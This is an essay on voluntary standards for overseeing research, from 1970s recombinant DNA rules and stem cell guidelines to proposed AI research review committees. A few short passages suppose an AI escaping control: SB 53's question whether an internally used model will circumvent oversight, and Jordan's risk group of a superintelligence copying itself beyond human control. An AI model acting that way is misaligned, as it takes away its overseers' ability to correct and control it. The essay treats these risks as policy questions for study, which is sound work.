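# Voluntary standards for overseeing AI research, and why laboratories and companies adopt them

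## What a voluntary research standard is, and what existing review leaves out

A voluntary standard is a shared written rule for conduct that no law obliges an organisation to accept. Biologists have worked under such rules since the 1970s, when some of them called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. More recently, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made written promises about how they will test and handle those models. Some voluntary standards bind a laboratory almost as tightly as a law would, because funders refuse money to anyone who breaks them, while others are little more than public statements of good intentions.

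### What counts as a voluntary standard

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that gives rules or guidelines for products and production methods, "with which compliance is not mandatory". The same document would be a technical regulation if compliance were mandatory.

The US government uses the word more narrowly. OMB's *Revised Circular A-119* (2016), in which the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies when to rely on privately written standards, excludes "professional standards of personal conduct" and "institutional codes of ethics" from the term. Most rules about which experiments a scientist ought to run would fall under those exclusions, so a discussion of research needs the broader sense. The circular is still useful because it describes a good drafting process: interested parties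 can take part, no single interest dominates, participants get notice and time to object, an impartial appeal is available, and the result rests on general but not necessarily unanimous agreement. A policy that one company drafts for itself fails on openness and balance, whatever its content. Most AI safety frameworks fail in this way. These are the published policies in which AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Each company writes its own, so a framework is a shared standard only to the extent that companies copy one another or jointly promise to have one.

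Standards for conduct also differ from technical ones in the incentives they create. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, build their account of private regulation on this difference. A manufacturer that adopts the common shape of electrical plug gains from every other manufacturer that does the same, so nobody has to police the standard. With pollution controls, each manufacturer bears the whole cost of its own, while the benefit spreads to everyone, including its competitors. Each firm then does best as a free rider, gaining from the others' compliance without paying to comply itself, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Rules for AI research mostly create this second kind of incentive, though perhaps not all of them do. A common format for reporting test results would work more like the plug.

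Abbott and Snidal use "voluntary" to mean only that the law does not require compliance. Pressure from campaigners, customers' purchasing terms or the rules of a trade association can make a standard mandatory in practice. In research, the pressure often comes from a gatekeeper, meaning a funder, journal, supplier or computing provider that can refuse something researchers need. Without pressure, a standard can lack substance. Abbott and Snidal note that some firms adopted largely symbolic codes to avert mandatory regulation, some of which proved to be shams.

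### From principles to self-regulatory organisations

The lightest form is a statement of principles. The Belmont Report of 1979, which still guides American research on human participants, rests on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Jordan (2019) points out in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that the report offered recommendations, and that enforceable rules came only with later federal regulation. A code of conduct tells researchers more specifically what to do in a given situation, for example to use the fewest animals that will yield a valid result. Neither form requires anyone to review individual projects.

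Members of a review committee read a proposal before the work starts and can demand changes or refuse permission. Accreditation covers a whole organisation, which an outside body periodically judges against a standard. AAALAC International, a long-established example in animal research, grew out of the efforts of Chicago veterinarians in the early 1960s. Jordan describes it as more powerful and more global than its counterpart for research on people, but adds that there are questions about whether its programmes improve the care of animals. The most elaborate form of oversight is the self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes with powers granted by law. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers.

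A field can use several of these forms together. Research on human participants, for example, has the Belmont principles, local committees and an accreditation body, each with a different role.

### Who writes the rule, who must follow it, who enforces it

Under self-regulation, the organisations bound by a rule also write it, enforce it, or both. These arrangements vary considerably, and arguments about self-regulation often go wrong by treating writing a rule and enforcing it as the same thing.

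In the purest case, the companies that follow the standards also set them, and enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how AI might be governed at the point where providers run models for users, describes industry self-regulation this way. Its examples are the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association), individual companies' safety frameworks, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, and voluntary use of the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a government agency, but its framework is optional, like the other examples. *Beyond Training* excludes any scheme with independent auditors or accredited laboratories from its definition, but acknowledges that this is a choice of terminology and does not imply that an industry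 could not build one.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into concrete obligations, and industry has a substantial role in shaping those standards and codes. Public authorities then enforce the Act. Oversight of American research on human participants nearly reverses this arrangement, since the federal government wrote the rule and a committee at the university or hospital applies it to each project.

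Abbott and Snidal divide enforcement further, into monitoring what organisations do, deciding whether they have complied, and imposing sanctions. A scheme can do one of these well and lack another entirely. Separating them helps in judging proposed reforms. If the complaint is that AI companies judge their own compliance, for instance, adding outsiders to the drafting committee does not address it.

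### Research oversight and control of products

Research oversight is the review of a project before or during the work. It covers which experiments researchers run, how they run them, and whether they publish the results. Product control starts later, when someone wants to sell or release a finished product. A drug company is subject to both, since an ethics committee reviews the trial and a regulator decides whether the drug may go on sale.

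In much of AI, commercial products follow research quickly. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study of research ethics committees by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the example of systems that generate images from text, where commercial products followed the initial research in less than a year. A more serious difficulty arises when a company uses a model without ever releasing it.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system may run with fewer safeguards than the public version. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and they can give an internal system access to private code or permission to launch training runs. Staff may retrain it on company data, connect it to other systems and come to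 depend on it without any single event that looks like a release. The system is then doing useful work while helping to develop its successor. Internal use is already extensive. Kwon and Casper cite a report by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

Legislators have had trouble drawing this boundary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the term. A rule that covers too much of a laboratory's work can burden legitimate research, as Kwon and Casper recognise. But a standard that applied only at release would miss the period when a company's most capable model may have the widest permissions and the fewest outside observers.

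*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. An organisation that has the staff and tools to oversee the work may still have a gap if it decides that using them costs too much. Automating AI research could narrow the gap by improving monitoring tools, or widen it by increasing the need for oversight faster than people can supply it.

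### What existing committees review

Research oversight is routine in the life sciences. Jordan counted 11,913 institutional review boards, 1,362 biosafety committees and 1,491 animal care committees registered with US offices in September 2019. Of the animal care committees, 339 were outside the United States. Some institutions also have stem cell oversight committees. Law or the terms of federal funding now require most of this system, although parts of it began voluntarily. Veterinarians in Chicago, for example, were organising review boards before Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966.

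An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research for harm to its participants. In the US, these boards follow the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a project, require changes or reject it. It checks that researchers minimise the risks to participants, choose them fairly and obtain their informed consent. Federal agencies support research covered by the rule only if the institution has promised in writing to comply.

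Animal care committees ask whether researchers could replace animals with another method, use fewer animals, or refine the procedure to reduce their suffering. Veterinarians hold a powerful position on these committees. Biosafety committees review work with recombinant DNA and hazardous organisms, and match their scrutiny to the danger. Buying genetically modified rodents is exempt from biosafety review, for example, but researchers need approval from both the local committee and the director of the National Institutes of Health to give a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control.

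These committees review only research that involves human participants, animals, or biological agents, and most AI research involves none of them. Suppose a company trains a language model on text from public websites. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual whom the researcher interacts with or intervenes upon, or whose identifiable private information or biological samples the researcher uses. The company does not interact with the people who wrote the text, and what they posted for anyone to read is generally not private. Even where the data identify people, the rule exempts secondary research on publicly available information. If the company funds the work itself, the rule probably does not apply at all, because it covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. However, a university IRB may well review an experiment in which volunteers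 talk to a chatbot.

A project can pass ethics review without anyone asking about its wider harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that ethics committees look almost entirely at how researchers conduct a study. It drew on existing literature, workshops with 42 members of research institutions and eight interviews. It lists controversial work that passed institutional ethics review, including image-recognition projects that claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality. Some companies have their own ethics committees, often better funded than academic ones, but many keep their procedures and decisions secret.

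American IRBs have this narrow focus because the Common Rule prescribes it. Under the rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The same paragraph requires the board to weigh the risks to participants against the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. The board therefore counts the value of new knowledge in a project's favour without considering the harm that its later use could cause.

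One argument for keeping the task of institutional review boards (IRBs) small is that critics already accuse them of overreach. Another is that a committee chosen for its knowledge of consent forms may know little about labour markets or surveillance. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, acknowledges the complaint about overreach but still recommends that IRBs try to reduce risks to living people whom a study endangers without enrolling them. This would extend review to bystanders, but not obviously to people harmed years later when someone applies the results.

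Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with the founders of a review programme at the university, shows the effect on researchers. David Magnus, a bioethicist, recalls a team building wearable robotic devices that had dealt thoroughly with the risks to its participants but had not considered the privacy problems likely to appear once people wore the devices outside the laboratory. His colleague Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, says that researchers can pursue, publish and share AI projects without any structured reflection on ethics or society.

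Biosafety committees come closest to an exception. When Jordan wrote, some of them also reviewed "dual use" research, which is legitimate work whose results someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. That review considered what other people might do with the knowledge, but it covered only particular biological agents and types of experiment.

### What a standard for AI research might cover

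Harm to society is the broadest concern, and includes discrimination, surveillance and damage to institutions that no individual participant would experience as an injury. Misuse is the AI version of the dual-use problem, since a published method or a model's abilities may help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. Loss of control, in which a system escapes the oversight of the people running it, could happen during the research itself. This risk is already named in SB 53, under which large developers are asked how they assess the chance that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The least settled concern is possible harm to AI systems themselves. Jordan suggests that a review committee should include people who "speak for the systems", as veterinarians speak for laboratory animals, though the strength of that comparison depends on whether AI systems have interests. Ethics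 committees traditionally review a project once, before work begins. This suits these concerns poorly, because some of the harms appear only after publication and a model's dangerous abilities may become apparent only during training.

Proposals for AI review committees are meant to fill some of the gaps in existing review. But a company that trains models with its own money rarely needs anyone's permission to run an experiment. Even the California and New York statutes require only summaries of its risk assessments, not prior approval of the research. A fuller voluntary standard would slow such a company down and require it to disclose some of what it now keeps secret, and the company might lose its lead over competitors that had not signed.

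## How biologists wrote rules for their own research

In 1974, eleven biologists publicly asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were, and biologists accepted the delay. Within two years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, had issued detailed rules. Three decades later, another committee followed this example when it wrote the National Academies' *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005), this time without the government.

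### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make rodent cells cancerous, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 new methods had made it possible for many laboratories to splice DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who assembled a small committee of people working in or near the field.

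In a letter to *Science* in July 1974, the committee asked researchers to hold off on two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee advised caution, but not a halt, in splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. Some of the signatories had invented the methods, so the pause covered their own work too. The committee could not compel anyone, but researchers appear to have observed the pause.

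The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 140 scientists came, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Berg and his fellow organisers chose the participants, and working groups arrived with draft recommendations. The participants agreed to end the pause, provided that researchers built containment into the design of each experiment and matched its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

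The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned this principle into specific rules. They graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary bench with standard precautions, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the most dangerous pathogens. They graded the bacteria separately. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, EK2 a strain so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 a strain whose weakness further tests had confirmed. The required combination depended mainly on where the DNA came from. Random fragments of primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because the NIH considered primate DNA the most likely to carry viruses that could infect people. Frog DNA required less containment. The guidelines still prohibited a few experiments, including cloning the genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing altered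 organisms.

Much of this scale was informed guesswork, since nobody had measured the risks, but it was easy to adjust. When years of work produced no sign of harm, the NIH could lower the requirements for one class of experiment without reopening the argument about the others, and it did so repeatedly from 1978. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, so they covered most academic biologists at the time.

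Critics objected mainly to what the scientists had left out. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, so the participants discussed little besides safety. Later in 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had imposed and lifted the pause on their own authority, although the issues went well beyond their technical competence. The organisers could reasonably reply that safety was the subject their participants knew about, and that a wider agenda might have produced no agreement in less than four days. The National Academies committee considered it generally accepted that Asilomar and its aftermath had reassured Congress and the public, which allowed the research to continue.

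Including outsiders would not necessarily have wrecked the agreement. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of local residents had reviewed them. The panel heard evidence for months and let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

### Why stem cell research lacked federal rules

Embryonic stem cells can develop into a wide variety of other cells. In 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin reported isolating human ones from a blastocyst, an embryo a few days old with about 200 cells. Obtaining the cells destroys the embryo, which some people regard as destroying a human being. Since the mid-1990s Congress has therefore forbidden federal spending on research that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on cell lines (populations of cells that keep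 dividing in the laboratory), but only lines that already existed. Officials first thought about 60 lines qualified, but by 2005 the number was about 22, all of them grown on mouse cells and so at some risk of contamination.

The research remained legal under federal law. Scientists with private money went on deriving new lines, some states banned the work, and California decided to pay for it. But when the government declined to fund most of this research, it also gave up much of the oversight that comes with federal grants. The NIH had drafted ethical guidelines during the Clinton presidency, but the administration changed after the 2000 election before the agency had made any grants under them. Bush considered the guidelines no longer necessary.

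A policy meant to distance the government from embryo research thus left the field with fewer rules than federal funding would have brought. The National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise on science under a congressional charter, started a project to fill the gap. In 2002 they had already called for federal funding of stem cell research and a legally enforceable ban on cloning to produce a child.

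### Who wrote the 2005 guidelines

The National Academies wrote their stem cell guidelines on behalf of the scientific community and without government involvement, according to the accompanying press release, *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005). Two private foundations, Ellison and Greenwall, helped to pay for the work. Half of the committee's ten members were laboratory scientists. The others were a law professor, a paediatrician who directed an ethics programme, an anthropologist, a trustee of the Arthritis Foundation, and a bioethicist who co-chaired the committee with a cancer researcher.

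Bioethicist Jonathan Moreno described the process in *The National Academies' Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem-Cell Research* (BioPharm International, 2005). The committee deliberated for eight months, held a two-day public workshop and reviewed other countries' rules. It found that nearly all of those rules prohibited cloning to produce a child and growing embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, which gave it two existing limits it could draw on.

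This committee was broader than the group at Asilomar, and it discussed ethics at length. But it also started from a restricted question, since it assumed that the research would continue and did not reopen the debate about whether it should. Its roster includes nobody from an organisation opposed to embryo research. Senator Sam Brownback, a Republican from Kansas, accordingly dismissed the result as an attempt to "put a good face on an unethical line of research", as California Healthline's *National Academies Panel Releases Voluntary Ethical Guidelines on Human Embryonic Stem Cell* reported.

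It is hard to see how the committee could have satisfied Brownback, since people who think an activity should not happen at all have little reason to help write rules for doing it well. Still, the restriction limits what such a text can achieve. Researchers can use it to assure the public that they are following a defensible procedure, but it cannot settle the dispute that made the procedure necessary.

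### Permitted, reviewed and barred experiments

The committee sorted experiments into three groups, as the NIH had sorted recombinant DNA work by the containment it needed. The National Academies text assigns each group a different level of review.

| Group | Examples | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Laboratory work on existing cell lines from donors the researcher cannot identify | To notify the oversight committee and document where the cells came from and that other required reviews are complete |
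| Reviewed | Deriving a new cell line by any method; putting human embryonic stem cells into animals; work in which the researcher could learn who the donors were | The oversight committee's approval in advance |
| Barred for the time being | Growing a human embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the first sign of a body axis if that comes sooner; putting human embryonic stem cells into the early embryo of another primate; breeding animals that have received such cells | No approval is available |

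The committee sorted experiments mainly by how seriously they touched on moral concerns, such as the status of the embryo or the boundary between humans and animals, whereas the 1976 sorting had been based on physical danger. It expected most laboratory work with existing lines to raise no serious ethical issue, so it placed only a light burden on that work. Among the experiments that needed review, it asked for the strongest justification for those in which human cells might contribute substantially to an animal's brain. It added the words "at this time" to the list of barred experiments because it thought later discoveries might remove some concerns and create others.

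Many of the other provisions protected donors. Researchers had to get consent from everyone whose eggs, sperm or embryos they used, and could not pay donors more than their direct expenses. They also could not ask a fertility clinic to produce more eggs than a patient's treatment required. Where practical, the doctor treating the patient and the scientist who wanted the embryo were to be different people.

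### The oversight committees

The National Academies committee asked every institution doing the research to create an embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee to apply these rules. Each ESCRO committee was to include experts in developmental biology, stem cells, molecular biology, assisted reproduction, law and ethics, and representatives of the public. It would judge the scientific merit of proposals, check compliance, keep records of cell lines and train researchers.

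An institution could build its embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee out of existing members of its institutional review board (IRB), but the committee was not to be a subcommittee of the IRB. IRBs protect research participants, and most work on anonymous cell lines has none. Without a separate committee, nobody would have been responsible for asking whether an experiment that mixed human and animal cells was justified. The drafters said they hesitated to recommend another layer of bureaucracy, and thought the burden worthwhile only because the research was so new and contentious.

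The National Academies' guidelines carried no sanctions, so the Academies asked funders to check compliance when they assessed applications, journals to ask for evidence of compliance before publication, and review committees to ask for it when a project came up for renewal. The drafters also wanted an independent national body to keep the guidelines up to date, but not to approve individual projects.

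Some critics thought this was too lax. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, a California advocacy group, wanted mandatory regulations and a national agency to enforce them. Britain had one, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licensed each project that used embryos. The drafters partly agreed with the critics. They saw clear advantages in government action and regarded their own system as the best available without it. So the disagreement was largely about whether a voluntary scheme would reduce the pressure on legislators to act. Several states made their own rules, but Congress did not create a national agency like Britain's.

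### How California turned the guidelines into regulations

California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, and the new state funding agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), needed rules quickly. In July 2005, three months after the Academies published their text, CIRM's working group on standards recommended adopting it as interim regulations. *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) reports that the group then held eight public meetings over a year, and that CIRM received more than 125 written comments and issued 78 formal responses. The final regulations took effect in November 2006 and were legally binding on research that CIRM paid for.

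Public involvement changed the content of the rules. The most frequent comments at CIRM's meetings around the state concerned the use of women's eggs, and the final rules went further on this subject than the Academies had. Researchers had to establish that egg donors understood what they had agreed to, where the Academies had asked only for informed consent. Institutions had to provide free treatment for medical complications of the donation. CIRM could also investigate and penalise violations, which the Academies never had the power to do. This account comes from Lomax, who worked for CIRM, but the additions themselves are a matter of record.

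Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Maryland also drew on the guidelines when they moved to fund or regulate the research, according to the National Academies (2010). The voluntary text was useful to these states because their officials could start from a finished draft and argue about the provisions they disliked.

### Revising the text, 2006 to 2010

Nobody else created the independent national body the drafters had asked for, so in 2006 the Academies set up a privately funded advisory committee. It gathered complaints in several ways, including a website, an email list and a panel of representatives from seven ESCROs. The first amendments, which the National Academies (2007) explain one by one, dealt with problems people had encountered in using the rules.

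One problem was the wording. Researchers had to document both the "provenance" of their cells and the donors' consent, and many could not tell how the two differed. The two requirements were the same, so the committee rewrote the sentence. A second problem was that the older lines approved for federal funding could not meet the new consent rule, because nobody could establish whether anonymous donors had supplied eggs or sperm for the original embryos. Strictly applied, the rule would have barred institutions that followed the guidelines from using the only lines the federal government would fund, so the committee exempted those lines. It also clarified that several institutions could share one ESCRO, as three in New York were already doing. It put off more contentious issues, such as paying egg donors.

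In 2008 the committee recommended that institutions periodically audit their embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committees and publish the findings, as R&D World reported at the time. Each institution would still be auditing a committee it had appointed.

President Obama lifted the Bush restrictions in March 2009, and in July the NIH issued its own guidelines for the research it funded. Many of the consent provisions closely resembled those that the Academies and others had written earlier. But the NIH guidelines covered less, because the agency would fund work only on lines from embryos left over from fertility treatment, and federal money still could not be used to derive new lines. The Academies' committee advised researchers to follow the NIH guidelines where the two texts overlapped and its own elsewhere.

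A small change in the National Academies' 2010 revision reflects the shift in authority. The earlier text said that an ESCRO committee should oversee each institution's work. The revision said only that many institutions require such oversight, though it still told those deriving new stem cell lines or mixing federal and private funding to keep their committees. The advisory committee then disbanded. Its final report noted that the field seemed to have no other neutral forum for discussing such issues.

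### The international society's guidelines

Researchers now most often cite the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional society. The first version, in 2006, closely followed those of the Academies. In 2016 the society widened its guidelines from stem cells to human embryo research in general, and proposed a specialised review process for all such work. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* records the expert discussion behind the next revision, in 2021. That revision took the 14-day limit off the list of forbidden work and asked national academies and others to lead a public discussion about whether to allow longer experiments. By then scientists could keep embryos alive for nearly 14 days, so a limit that had barely affected their work was starting to constrain it. Critics could fairly ask whether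 a profession should relax its own limit when it becomes inconvenient. The society did not abolish the limit outright, though, and legal limits still applied in countries that had them.

The latest changes concern embryo models, structures that researchers grow from stem cells to imitate an early embryo. In 2021 the society asked for closer review of models that include the supporting tissues an embryo needs to implant than of models that lack them. *Self-patterning of human stem cells into post-implantation lineages*, a 2023 paper, applied this distinction. According to its ethics statement, the structures lack these tissues and so do not count as embryos under the society's guidelines, and Yale's ESCRO approved the work. In 2025 a working group proposed in *Stem cell-based embryo models* that every three-dimensional, organised human model be reviewed in proportion to its complexity. The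 society updated its guidelines along these lines that year.

France has adapted the society's recommendations and put them into effect nationally, and bodies in Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain have made proposals, according to *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a 2026 review. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* noted in 2021 that the United States, by contrast, had no federal rule requiring institutions to oversee human embryo research, except for research leading to treatments that the Food and Drug Administration reviews.

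### How many institutions complied

No complete count exists of the institutions that adopted the National Academies' stem cell guidelines. The National Academies stated in 2010 that most major American research institutions had adopted them wholly or in large part, but it gave no figures and was describing the success of its own guidelines. King and Perrin (2014), in *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy*, reported more cautiously that many institutions had created special committees while others relied on their institutional review boards or animal care committees. The NIH, a government agency, set up an embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee for its in-house scientists in response to the guidelines, although it had no obligation to do so.

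States and institutions did not accept every provision. The Academies required consent from all egg and sperm donors, including anonymous ones whose donations had gone to fertility patients. Several states and institutions declined to adopt this rule because they saw no clear legal need for it, and the advisory committee acknowledged that others might be overlooking it. New York decided to let researchers compensate egg donors, a practice the Academies opposed. An institution could therefore adopt the guidelines "in large part" and still leave out some of the more demanding requirements.

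It is harder to tell whether the committees prevented misconduct. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, suspected in 2013 that they had, but suggested giving their routine work to existing boards. Lomax replied in *CIRM Supporting a Remarkable Experiment in Research Ethics* that the committees were still useful, and pointed to cases in which they had acted to keep research within CIRM's rules. Neither man had a comparison group of similar institutions without committees, and one would have been hard to find.

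The system has since weakened. In The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?*, Kate MacDuffie of the University of Washington says that some institutions doing stem cell research no longer have a committee, that many committees lack resources, and that policies vary considerably between universities. She was speaking after a November 2025 meeting at Asilomar on brain organoids, clusters of human neurons grown in the laboratory. Stanford's summary of the meeting, *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026), adds that university boards look at one project at a time and that professional societies update their guidelines too slowly for the field. Both complaints follow from the 2005 design, which left decisions to local committees and relied on a national body, now gone, to monitor the whole field.

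### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the use. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was slightly more permissive, saying that trials might be acceptable in future under strict conditions, such as the lack of a reasonable alternative. The experiment did not come close to meeting that condition, because there are established ways to avoid passing HIV from a father to a child.

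He Jiankui nevertheless presented his work as consistent with the 2017 report. The report's conditional wording gave him something to cite, although an outright ban would probably not have stopped him. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and evaded supervision. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what he did, but carried no serious penalty. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

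Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University also edited human embryos, but for laboratory study. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos* describes how the university had adopted a policy on embryo research in 2008, informed by the Academies' guidelines. The university convened two further committees to examine this project and kept their members' names from the researchers. This process worked for researchers who submitted to it, but a scientist who forges his approval avoids such review entirely.

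In 2002 the Academies judged that a voluntary moratorium would probably not prevent reproductive cloning, because private fertility clinics had the technology and did not depend on federal grants. In the 1970s, the threat of losing a grant had deterred nearly every biologist who might have broken the recombinant DNA rules. AI companies that pay for their own research are closer to the fertility clinics in this respect.

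### The call not to create mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. The scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary, and they asked funders not to support work towards that goal. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs.

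Like the 1974 letter, the call was signed by some people who were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. But Berg's committee wanted time to find safe ways of doing the experiments, while the 2024 group doubted that any containment would be good enough, since an accident or deliberate misuse could defeat it.

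This is an easier case than gene editing because few laboratories have the relevant skills, the project would be expensive, and no patient or customer is waiting for a mirror bacterium. The scientists also called for restraint early, when they estimated that building one was at least a decade away. On that estimate, their call was still untested in 2026, because nobody could yet build what it asked scientists not to build. The harder decisions concern the steps on the way, such as making a working mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery with which cells make proteins. A mirror ribosome would help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Participants at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed where along this path researchers should stop.

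## Designs for committees that review AI research

Biologists could usually name the experiments that worried them, such as splicing genes from a tumour virus into gut bacteria or growing a human embryo past 14 days. AI researchers have no agreed list of this kind, so anyone designing a committee to review their work has to decide which projects it will see, as well as who sits on it and what they ask. Existing designs differ most on which projects need review and whether the committee can stop them.

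### A new committee or a broader one

Sara Jordan proposed in 2019 that each institution set up a new committee, modelled mainly on biosafety committees because those review the research whose dangers are least certain. The committee would have at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one person from outside the institution. It would assess only the harm a project might do to people, animals, the environment or national security. It would not criticise the project's methods or judge the value of AI research in general.

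The committee's level of scrutiny would depend on which of four risk groups a project falls into. The groups are based on how badly a system could interfere with human judgement and welfare and how ready the countermeasures are. Group 1 includes a game that adapts to its player, and group 2 includes diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it. Group 3 includes systems that form emotional bonds with people, and group 4 includes a superintelligence that could copy itself beyond human control. Researchers would only have to notify the committee of a group 1 project, but would need its approval before starting one in group 2. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would also go to a national committee, which Congress would have to create.

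This scale works best when researchers know in advance what they are making, as biologists did when the NIH graded their experiments by the source of the DNA. An AI project could start in group 1 and finish in group 3 if the model developed unexpected abilities during training. Jordan also adapts the biosafety exemption for buying genetically modified rodents, so her proposed committee would not review the purchase of a commercial AI system for study. That could exempt a team looking for ways to make a commercial model help with a chemical weapon, unless a separate check for dual use caught the project.

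In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute instead recommended broadening the research ethics committees that universities and companies already have. Researchers would write a statement of how their work might affect society, and committees would recruit members from more disciplines, along with people whom the research is likely to affect. For high-risk projects, researchers would assess the risks themselves at the design stage. The committee would then review the project during development and again before publication, and might look at its actual effects two or three years later.

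Repeated review handles dangers that emerge during a project better than Jordan's scale does, but it adds work for committees that are already struggling. Many members are unpaid volunteers, many lack technical knowledge of AI, and some researchers have abandoned projects because review took so long. The Ada Lovelace Institute also left open whether a committee should reject a project because of its likely effect on society. Some participants in its workshops thought the statements would expose projects that were clearly too risky. Others did not want institutions policing harms that had not happened, and preferred a committee that required the statement without judging its contents. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes a middle course by withholding a grant until researchers have responded to reviewers' concerns.

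### Review inside companies

Companies mostly began by reviewing research on their own users. In 2014, Facebook researchers published an experiment that changed what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds to test whether this affected their emotions. The researchers had not asked for specific consent. Critics also objected that no institutional review board (IRB) had reviewed the experiment, as *IRB Collaborations With Tech Companies Could Mean What to the IRB?* (2017) recounts.

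*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the review process that the company then built. Employees took every proposal to a research lead trained in ethics, who could quickly approve routine work such as testing the colour of a button. Proposals about particular groups of people, or about deeply personal matters, went to a group of five experts. The research could begin only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the risks.

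This formally gave each of the five reviewers a veto, but only over projects that reached them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's rules for experimenting on you*, all five were employees, and senior managers decided which proposals they saw. Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, said at the time that the board needed someone who couldn't be fired.

Microsoft, which now trains its own general-purpose models, documents its current process more fully than most. It formed its research ethics programme in 2013, and the programme's IRB has been registered with the US government since 2017. The programme reviews academic research that involves people or their data, and gives researchers a list of questions about the possible effects of using a particular dataset. Jordan wanted AI committees to go further than registration and give a written assurance that they would follow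 set rules.

Microsoft has a second review route for AI. In 2016, Eric Horvitz, one of its senior scientists, and Brad Smith, its president, founded the Aether Committee, which helped develop a review programme for "Sensitive Uses" of AI. Both routes could miss an experiment with a new training method if it involved no personal data and nobody had yet planned a use for it. The safety frameworks of other frontier AI developers leave a similar gap because they start from what a model can do rather than from a research proposal.

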